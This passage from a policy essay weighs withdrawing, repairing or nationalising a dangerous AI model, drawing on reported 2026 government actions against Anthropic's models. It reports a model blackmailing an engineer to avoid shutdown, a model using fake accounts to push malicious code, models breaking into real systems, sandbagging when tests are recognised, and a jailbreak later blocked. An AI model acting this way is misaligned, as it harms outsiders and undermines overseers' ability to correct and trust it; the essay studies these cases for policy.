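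Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Mythos return to a group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

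The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

The two sides never agreed on whether this was necessary. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The published evidence on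 the technique favours Anthropic, since other cybersecurity experts supported the company in an open letter. But the government's specialists rejected the first fix, which suggests they thought a fix was needed.

### What the episode proves

A government can have a leading model taken out of service the same day. Access ended about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call and less than five hours after the letter. Anthropic's size did not protect it. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it said the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This is evidence against the prediction that politicians will always shield a large provider. The evidence is weaker because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and officials might have given a company they liked a longer hearing.

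The withdrawal was also unusually easy. Fable was three days old, so hardly anyone had rebuilt their work around it, and most customers could return to whatever they had used on 8 June. A model in service for two years would be harder to remove, for the reasons in MIRI's essay.

The government's stated concern was also misuse, so engineers could add a filter for a known jailbreak technique and count how often the filter worked. Blocking one kind of request doesn't change a misaligned model's aims, and a model that recognises tests may pass them despite being misaligned. Officials were satisfied about the jailbreak after three weeks, but that might not be enough time to satisfy anyone about a model's aims. A withdrawal for misalignment could last much longer, and customers would need a fallback they could live with for months.

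In June, customers had reasonable fallbacks, though fewer than Sacks's count of five companies implies. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was on hold. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. Customers who wanted a replacement from Anthropic or OpenAI mostly had to use that company's previous models.

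Such an order also works only if the provider runs the model on computers it controls or can cut off. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no provider can recall those copies.

### Seven months at the Pentagon

By then, the US Department of Defense had spent months trying to stop using Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk". President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, Fortune (2026) reported.

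Sources told Reuters that the military was still using Claude despite the blacklisting, and that it had used Claude to support operations in the conflict with Iran, according to a report carried by Air Force Times (2026) on 19 March. Two days earlier, in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products.

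"It's simple to swap out the models", a source close to the defence software company Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Replacing what people had built around the model took time. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and automated workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of it. The replacement models also needed security approval for classified networks. One contractor's chief executive told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

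Many staff did not want to switch. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. Others complied and did by hand, in Microsoft Excel, what Claude had done for them. Manual work like this is also a fallback, though a slow one.

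Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, a week after the six months ran out. He told reporters that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

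| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Time in service before the order | 3 days | More than a year |
| Time from the order to the end of use | Under 5 hours | About 7 months |
| The government's stated concern | Hostile users could get round the safeguards | The provider's limits on military use |
| Main fallback | Other Claude models and rivals' existing models | Rivals' models, once approved and connected |

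Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that month that the replacement had no operational impact. According to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models. Sankar is not a neutral source, since he also said that the freedom to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Michael, who ran the change, said that it had "been great" and that users preferred the new models. In March, however, one contractor had told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Nobody has published a comparison of the military's work before and after the change, so the safest conclusion is that the change was possible but its effect on that work is unknown.

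The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude in less than seven months. The government chose a six-month period because it wanted the work to go on, and nobody claimed that Claude was dangerous to run in the meantime. If officials had believed it was, they could have cut access overnight, though that would have left many more people working in Excel. The two cases differ because withdrawing a model takes hours, while replacing it can take months if people have built their work around it.

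The courts also considered the danger of interruption. In August a judge ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic more widely (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court, ruling on a separate designation, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down unexpectedly during military operations (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges were concerned about a provider's restrictions, but anyone who wanted to keep a misaligned model in service could make the same argument about a regulator's order to withdraw it.

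### What counts as a substitute

Financial regulators have had to define more carefully what makes a supplier hard to replace. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under it, European authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical after considering how badly its failure would disrupt financial services, which firms rely on it and whether they do so for critical or important functions. They also consider substitutability, which depends on whether real alternatives exist, even partial ones, and how difficult it would be to move data and work to them, given the cost, the time and the risks of the move.

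Sacks's five companies are relevant only to the first part. The Pentagon had several rivals to choose from but still needed seven months, because switching was the hard part. It was hard even though the military, as former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn told Scientific American, used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent acting on its own. A company whose AI agents place orders and change records without supervision would presumably have more to rebuild.

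Britain defines criticality in a similar way. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. British rules also require banks to identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the point beyond which disruption to the service would cause intolerable harm.

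A firm can use an impact tolerance to test whether a model is replaceable. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen payments for fraud and decides that it can manage without the screening for four hours. If a second model is already connected and tested, the bank can switch in minutes and the first model is replaceable. If the second model needs three weeks of testing, the first is not replaceable for this purpose, even if many rivals sell something similar. The same bank might use the same model to draft marketing emails, where a three-week gap would hardly matter. Replaceability therefore depends on the service, and a regulator who wants to withdraw a model would need to know whether it can be replaced in the services that matter most.

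These rules deal with interruption, not danger, so they could work against a withdrawal. A regulator who has formally found that disruption at a provider could threaten financial stability will find it hard to order that disruption. Still, the rules seem more likely to help, because an official who knows in advance which services can switch within four hours can guess much less and rely less on the provider's word.

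Some customers are already preparing for a model's withdrawal. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on only one model, and the department now uses several. Having several models does not remove every problem with switching. Kahn worries that users who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong will keep checking for those mistakes after it is replaced, while the new model makes different ones.

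### When every customer switches at once

Financial firms in the EU must have exit strategies for suppliers that support their critical functions. But each firm writes its own, so fifty firms can all name the same rival supplier as their fallback. Any one of them could switch without trouble, but if they all switch on the same day, that supplier may not have enough computing power to serve them.

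Suppose customers use 100 units of AI computing a day, of which provider A supplies 40 and its rivals supply 60. The rivals are running at 80% of capacity, so they could supply 75 in all. If A closed, they could replace only 15 of its 40 units, leaving customers 25 units short. Unlike the money a central bank can create for a bank that has run short, the data centres needed to fill this gap can't be built overnight.

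A withdrawal need not cause this shortage, because A would still have its chips. If A has an older model that needs no more computing per task than the withdrawn one, it can run that model on the same machines and serve all 40 units. Anthropic did roughly this in June. The shortage returns if officials distrust all of A's models. A could then rent its machines to rivals, but this would take time and would work only if the rivals' models run well on that kind of chip.

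Providers do not generally publish how much spare capacity they have, so outsiders cannot tell how realistic the example is. Even in the bad case, three-quarters of the work could continue, and the harm would depend on which quarter stopped. If hospitals and payment systems got capacity first and people making videos waited, a shortage of 25 units might be tolerable. When Mythos returned in June, access followed a roughly similar order, with selected American companies and agencies getting it before everyone else. But officials had two weeks to decide who should be on that list, and in an overnight withdrawal they would need to have written one beforehand.

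### When the replacement has the same fault

Customers gain little from switching if the new model is dangerous in the same way. This possibility came up in June, when Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

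Anthropic cited this as a reason the order was unnecessary. But if the behaviour in Amazon's report had been a serious danger, the same tests would have shown that the fallbacks were dangerous too, and that the government had moved the public from one faulty model to several others. An administration official gave Axios a possible answer: other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. That answer is coherent, since a model can reproduce one demonstration without being as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws in general. But it means the government objected to how capable Fable was, not to a fault that only Fable had.

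Misalignment could also be common to several models. Developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, and some train one model on the outputs of another. Engineers also take their methods with them when they move between companies. Albergotti counts that mobility as an advantage when a company fails, but it could also spread methods that produced a misaligned model. Mehta cites experiments, involving more than one leading model, in which models underperformed on purpose when they recognised a test.

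The earlier example of a misaligned model with a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage in a year shows how much this matters. The expected damage was $20 billion, and withdrawing the model cost customers $10 billion. Let *p* be the chance that the replacement has the same fault and would be just as harmful. Withdrawal then prevents expected damage of

$20 billion × (1 − *p*)

Switching costs customers $10 billion. It avoids $20 billion of expected damage if *p* is zero but only $8 billion if *p* is 0.6, and it breaks even at 0.5. So even if every customer could switch at a known price, officials could not tell whether switching was worthwhile without some idea of how far the models' faults overlap.

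This affects the choice of fallback. An older model from the same provider is quick to bring in and runs on the same chips, but the same people built it using the same methods, so it may well share the fault. It is probably also less capable of doing damage. If it would do only half as much harm, the expected damage falls from $20 billion to $6 billion even with *p* at 0.6, and the withdrawal is worth its cost again. A rival's model is less likely to have the same fault but may be just as capable, and customers may need months to move to it. People working by hand would not share a model's misalignment, but an organisation can fall back on them only while it still employs enough people who know how to do the work.

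## The case that rescuing an AI provider keeps the danger running

If no fallback is good enough, officials will be tempted to support the provider and leave the dangerous model running while engineers try to repair it. The case against this is that it solves the provider's problem but leaves everyone else exposed to the model.

### The argument in steps

In the argument below, "support" means either a financial rescue or forbearance.

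1. A failing bank is dangerous because it is short of money, and a rescue can supply the money.
2. A misaligned model is dangerous because of how it behaves in service, and money does not change how it behaves.
3. Supporting the provider keeps the model in service.
4. Therefore, supporting the provider prolongs people's exposure to the danger.

Step 1 explains why a rescue that makes sense for a bank may not make sense for an AI provider. The conclusion depends only on steps 2 and 3, so it would hold even if bank rescues fix less than step 1 assumes.

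Step 3 applies more to forbearance than to financial support. Support prolongs exposure only if the model would otherwise have gone out of service. If a bankrupt provider's model would pass to a new owner, refusing a rescue changes little. But without forbearance, the regulator would order the model withdrawn.

The conclusion also doesn't show that support is a mistake. Doctors sometimes keep a patient on a drug with dangerous side effects because stopping it would be worse. Anyone who wants to advise governments against support needs a further premise:

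5. The exposure does more expected harm than withdrawing the model would.

### How long it is worth waiting for a repair

An illustration shows what premise 5 depends on. Suppose a model, more dangerous than the one in the earlier example, has a 1% chance each month of doing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a month. Suppose also that withdrawing it would cost customers $20 billion, paid once, to move their work elsewhere. Then

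break-even time = $20 billion ÷ $5 billion a month = 4 months

Leaving the model in service is cheaper on average only if engineers can repair it in less than about four months. Over a full year, the chance that the harm occurs is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. An official who left the model running for a year would therefore see no harm almost nine times in ten, and would probably look wiser than a colleague who had wanted to spend $20 billion on withdrawal.

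The break-even time is one month if withdrawal costs $5 billion and about a year if it costs $60 billion. Withdrawing a model therefore makes sense sooner if customers have already connected and tested another one.

Officials will not know in advance how long a repair will take. Suppose that engineers have the same chance *r* of finishing in any given month, and that the harm, with monthly chance *p* and size *H*, can happen only once. The expected harm *L* from leaving the model in service until the repair is this month's expected harm plus, if neither the harm nor the repair has happened, the same expected harm again:

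*L* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L*, which gives *L* = *pH* ÷ (*p* + *r* − *pr*)

| Chance of repair each month | Average time to repair | Expected harm if the model stays in service |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | $10 billion |
| 25% | 4 months | $19 billion |
| 10% | 10 months | $46 billion |
| 5% | 20 months | $84 billion |

If withdrawal costs $20 billion, waiting is almost exactly as good as withdrawing when the monthly chance of repair is 25%, but much worse when it is 10%. If withdrawal cost $60 billion, waiting would be reasonable even at 10%, but not at 5%.

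Officials who can't guess the chance of repair could set a deadline. Computer scientists study this as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must choose between renting skis each day and buying them. A good rule is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price and then buy. Here, officials would wait four months, when the expected harm equals the $20 billion cost of withdrawal, and then withdraw the model. If the repair takes three months, waiting costs $15 billion in expected harm and was the right choice. If it would have taken ten, officials incur $20 billion in expected harm plus $20 billion for the withdrawal. That total is twice the cost of withdrawing at the start, and it is the most they can incur under the rule. The rule fails if officials extend the deadline whenever the provider says it needs one more month. The cost of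 withdrawal may also rise during the wait as customers build more of their work around the model.

Withdrawal may also have running costs, as in MIRI's hospital problem. If the fallback costs customers $3 billion a month in lost output, withdrawal saves only $2 billion a month, and the break-even time becomes ten months. If the lost output exceeds $5 billion a month, withdrawal never pays, however long the repair takes.

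### When the harm would be permanent

The calculation works for harm that a society can recover from. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade losses of control over AI by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. A "deviation" is relatively easy to contain. A "bounded" loss does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

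For a strict loss of control, the answer depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If someone values the harm at $500 trillion, a thousand times the figure above, a monthly chance of 0.001% gives the same expected harm of $5 billion a month and the same break-even time of four months. At 0.01%, the expected harm is $50 billion a month and the break-even time is 12 days. No existing test can distinguish these two probabilities from each other or from zero. Putting any price on extinction is also doubtful, since nobody would be left to bear the loss or do better next time.

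Governments have a reason to lean towards withdrawal because they can restore a model that proves safe, as the US government did with Fable within three weeks, but nothing could reverse a strict loss of control. However, withdrawal can also cause permanent harm if patients die because a hospital has lost its AI. And if any conceivable chance of extinction were enough to justify withdrawal, no capable model could ever be in service. Officials would therefore need some evidence about the particular model before the permanence of a loss of control could justify withdrawing it.

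### How repairs have gone so far

The best-documented repair concerns blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in fictional dilemmas in which they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's short public version of *Teaching Claude why*. The full account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using software tools to carry out a task. In the unfamiliar setting, Claude tended to behave like the AIs in the text it had first learned from, including science fiction.

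The researchers first tried the obvious repair, training the model on dilemmas like those in the test. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with about three times as much data. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

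A less direct method worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This matched the 1% result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the improvement carried over better to a broader audit. The method depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

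The repair took about six months. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training, in November. Sonnet 4.5, released in September, had trained on dilemmas like the blackmail test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. An official who watched only the blackmail score would have declared the problem solved two months too early. The repair also came as new models, so customers who wanted it had to switch models anyway.

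Opus 4 was far less dangerous than the model in the illustration, and Kutasov and colleagues say that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. But if a truly dangerous model also took six months to repair, that would be past the break-even point.

Repairs may get faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of fault out of a model, including deception and flattery. Each attempt needed about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, public tests already existed for these faults, so the agents could measure their progress. A provider that has just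 discovered an unfamiliar kind of misalignment would first have to work out how to measure it.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the success of the advice conversations was an exception. Training can also introduce faults. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including training directly on misaligned behaviour while producing a model for release.

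### Knowing whether a repair worked

Suppose engineers announce a repair after four months, and there is a 30% chance that the repair has only taught the model to pass the test. If officials accept it, the expected harm over the following year is 30% of 11% of $500 billion, or about $17 billion. That is almost as much as withdrawal would have cost, and by then officials will no longer be under pressure to withdraw the model.

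A developer and an outside tester have already disagreed about how to interpret an apparent improvement in AI behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the internet connected and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training, the only explanation that would count as a repair, or because the newer models could tell that they were being tested.

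In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to know whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a partial check but is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

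People may also be exposed to a fault long before anyone starts to repair it. In four cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, seven months later, even though it was testing the model and keeping the records, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The break-even time is still four months from discovery, since officials can't undo earlier exposure. But a slow discovery is a reason to doubt the provider's claim that it would notice any further trouble.

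### How dangerous the current models are

A 1% monthly chance of a $500 billion disaster is much higher than the companies' own assessments suggest for current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's models separately. The company now rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

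METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples left out of the public version, they also judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

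This review supports both sides. If the risk is low, premise 5 is false for current models, and withdrawing one over a suspicion of misalignment would probably do more harm than good. But a model that is safe because it is not very capable becomes more dangerous as its capabilities grow, even if its alignment stays the same. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again found the catastrophic risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but added that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

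The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut parts of it but did neither. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company to be a check on it, since some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can end its access at will. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, who had compared outside evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks. Gyges is right about the difference in power, because a bank cannot end its supervisors' access. But METR published criticism that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so its agreement that the risk is low deserves some weight.

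### Can money pay for the repair?

Supporters of a rescue can object to step 2 because money pays for the engineers who change how a model behaves. If support raises the monthly chance of repair from 10% to 25%, expected harm in the table above falls from $46 billion to $19 billion, even though the model stays in service. Support would then shorten people's exposure, and the conclusion in step 4 would be wrong.

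The provider may also be the only organisation that can repair the model, because it has the model itself, the training data and the records of earlier attempts. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers might not be able to reproduce their results, because details of Anthropic's training systems may matter in ways they haven't documented. If the provider goes bankrupt and its engineers scatter, much of that knowledge may be lost. Automated researchers like those in the study by Chen and colleagues may make skill in repairing models less scarce, but whoever uses them will still need access to the model.

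Healthy finances could also let a provider be more careful. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. A company weeks from missing a payment would find that harder.

These are good reasons to keep a provider's engineers at work, but engineers can generally repair a model while it is out of service, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. Anthropic's auditors also noticed the blackmail problem in Claude 4 during training, before customers had reported anything. Some faults may appear only in ordinary use, which is a reason to let a small number of informed volunteers keep using the model, but not to keep it in every hospital.

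Money also may not speed up a repair very much. The dataset that fixed the blackmail problem was small and cheap by industry standards. Most of the effort went into finding the cause and trying many versions of the data. Public money could pay for more people to do this work, but they would still need a way to check whether they had succeeded.

If we rely on the provider to fix its model, we also rely on it to diagnose the problem. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that statement, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The first explanation may have been sincere, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which could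 simply replace a misconfigured test but may have to withdraw a misaligned model.

### Saving the company without the model

Step 3 fails if the government lends the provider money on condition that it withdraws the model, because the staff can then work on a repair without exposing the public to danger. This objection refutes the view that all support for a provider is dangerous, but it doesn't weaken the case against forbearance.

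The condition may be hard to maintain. Suppose the government lends $10 billion to a provider whose main model had been earning $1 billion a month. The provider can't repay the loan until it can sell that model or a successor. The officials who must decide whether the repair is good enough are then also waiting for the government to be repaid. Officials had a similar conflict between safety and money in the Nvidia affair. One solution would be to let an agency that had no part in the loan judge the repair.

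The model might also be able to stay in service with fewer permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. A bank could let a model draft payments but require a person to send them. If such limits cut the monthly chance of harm from 1% to 0.25%, expected harm would fall to $1.25 billion a month and the break-even time would rise from 4 months to 16. Support with strict limits would therefore give engineers another year. However, each customer would have to apply the limits, and approving every payment by hand would make the model less useful. The limits would also offer less protection against a model that actively tried to get round them.

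### If AI faults are mostly ordinary

Some researchers reject premise 5 because they regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, and that governments should prepare to withstand accidents of many kinds. In their view, drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

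Many AI faults fit this description. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One cause was that it counted a prescription for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat. The fault was serious, but it was easy to explain, and people who understood it could correct it.

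For faults like this, the break-even calculation also supports repairing the model while it stays in service. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance each month of doing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a month, so a withdrawal costing $20 billion would take more than 16 years to pay for itself. People who favour withdrawal can accept this, since their argument concerns faults that could do far more damage.

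The two sides therefore differ mainly over how common very damaging faults are likely to be, and the evidence so far is mixed. In support of the normal-technology view, no misaligned model has yet caused a catastrophe, and METR considers the present risk low. But critical institutions have sometimes adopted AI quickly. The Pentagon had built Claude into military operations after little more than a year. Mythos 5 also set up fake accounts to win over the software developer, something the sepsis tool never did with a doctor.

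People who see AI as a normal technology do accept some sudden stops. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators tightened the use of circuit breakers, which briefly halt trading when prices move too fast. These halts cause little disruption because traders know beforehand what will trigger them and when trading will resume. Customers of a misaligned model would know what could trigger a halt only if a regulator had published its criteria in advance, and nobody could promise them when service would resume.

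## The case for using a rescue to take control and pause

A government that pays for a rescue can set conditions, and in bank rescues these often included control of the bank. The government could likewise take control of a failing AI provider, withdraw its dangerous model, and keep the engineers at work until they had repaired it. If this worked, it would address the objection that a rescue keeps a dangerous model running, because the new owner would have withdrawn it.

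The case is strongest when a provider with a dangerous model has run out of money. It is much weaker when the provider is profitable, since the main proposals for a takeover apply only after a financial failure. Even after a takeover, the government might keep the model running for the income or for its own use.

### The control that came with bank rescues

When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008, it took a stake of nearly 80% and replaced the chief executive. Authorities can also take control without buying shares. In March 2023 a California regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver, which put the FDIC in charge instead of the bank's managers and shareholders. According to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026), the FDIC moved every deposit into a "bridge bank" that it ran, then sold some of the assets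 to First Citizens, a smaller bank. That same month the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy its rival Credit Suisse. They kept Credit Suisse's managers out of the talks, denied its shareholders a vote and threatened to remove its directors.

The FDIC usually takes over a failing bank on a Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan by the think tank New Consensus for dealing with failed banks and AI companies, counts more than 500 such takeovers since 2008. Officials could perhaps take over an AI provider the same way, so that customers returned on Monday to an older model.

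But the FDIC uses its control to keep a bank's services going. Depositors stay calm because they see almost no change. A government that took over a provider to pause its model would have to withdraw the service customers were paying for.

### From takeover to restart

A takeover and pause would need five things:

1. A trigger, such as a missed debt payment or a finding that the model is misaligned.
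2. A law that lets officials take over the company or order the model out of service.
3. Control of the computers that run the model and of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run a copy.
4. A fallback for customers.
5. A rule for deciding when the model may return.

In the United States the legal power to do this is in dispute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By claiming most of the country's AI computing power, the government could in effect stop private companies from training leading models without nationalising the companies. New Consensus would use the same law to assign a failing provider's computers and intellectual property to a new agency.

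*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, argues that the government could already order companies to slow down with little preparation. A reader of the project's blog objects that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, and that no president has used it to make data centres do less. The reader adds that the Supreme Court recently rejected, by six votes to three, a similarly novel use of another emergency law to impose tariffs. Another commenter replies that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the pandemic. These are only blog comments, but the first identifies a real weakness. If the legal basis is untested, a single judge could suspend the takeover and return the model to its provider.

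Legal control may not be enough either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A government that took over a provider would need its engineers to run the fallback and repair the model, but couldn't force them to stay.

New Consensus has useful ideas about weights and customers. Its agency could forbid a failing company to delete its model, even if the company's contracts required deletion. That would preserve the evidence engineers need to find a fault, but someone could steal the dangerous model or switch it back on. Important providers would also have to keep detailed technical documentation and plans for continuing service. New Consensus wants these so that customers notice no interruption, but they could also help officials move customers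 to a different model.

For the return to service, officials could adapt the AI Futures Project's idea of a maximum level of risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over the coming period, and the government would stop any company that exceeded the limit. The group's example is a limit of roughly 1% a month for an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the combined risk would be

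1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%

The AI Futures Project calls the limit "enormously high" and suggests it only because it assumes, for illustration, that full-speed development would carry a 75% risk. A government deciding whether to restart one model could set a much lower limit, since it would have other models to use in the meantime. It would still need assessors who could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

### Proposals that wait for a bankruptcy

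Under New Consensus's plan, a council of regulators would list the AI providers whose failure would badly disrupt hospitals, banks or government. When one of them was failing or likely to fail, a new agency would dismiss its managers, wipe out its shareholders and run the company. The company would then become a non-profit research institute, a little like the European physics laboratory CERN. Taxes on AI chips and large training runs, and premiums from the providers, would pay for the scheme.

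The institute would concentrate on safety research and would not have to release models early to please investors. For a bankrupt provider with a misaligned model, that would be much better than an ordinary bailout. But the government would take over a provider because it was insolvent, and the agency is instructed to maintain the service. Providers with more dangerous models would pay higher premiums, but the danger would not affect when the government took them over.

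*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, is also about AI firms running out of money. Ramzanali wants Congress to refuse to bail them out, and to insist on a public benefit such as shares if it gives any relief. The government would turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and continue research that companies had stopped funding. The paper mentions that AI could also cause a national security incident, but deliberately covers only crises of over-investment.

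A good reason to wait for insolvency is that failed companies are cheap. New Consensus would have the government pay only for physical assets at their current value and for intellectual property that has already earned revenue, less the company's debts. If a failed provider had data centres worth $40 billion, proven software worth $20 billion and debts of $70 billion, its debts would exceed those assets by $10 billion and the government would owe the shareholders nothing.

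A healthy provider would be expensive to take over. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, just over half the company would have cost more than $480 billion, over two-thirds of what Congress authorised for the 2008 bank rescue. A government could avoid that expense by ordering the model out of service, as the US did with Fable in June 2026 without owning any shares. A government with that power has much less need for a takeover.

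### When harm bankrupts the provider

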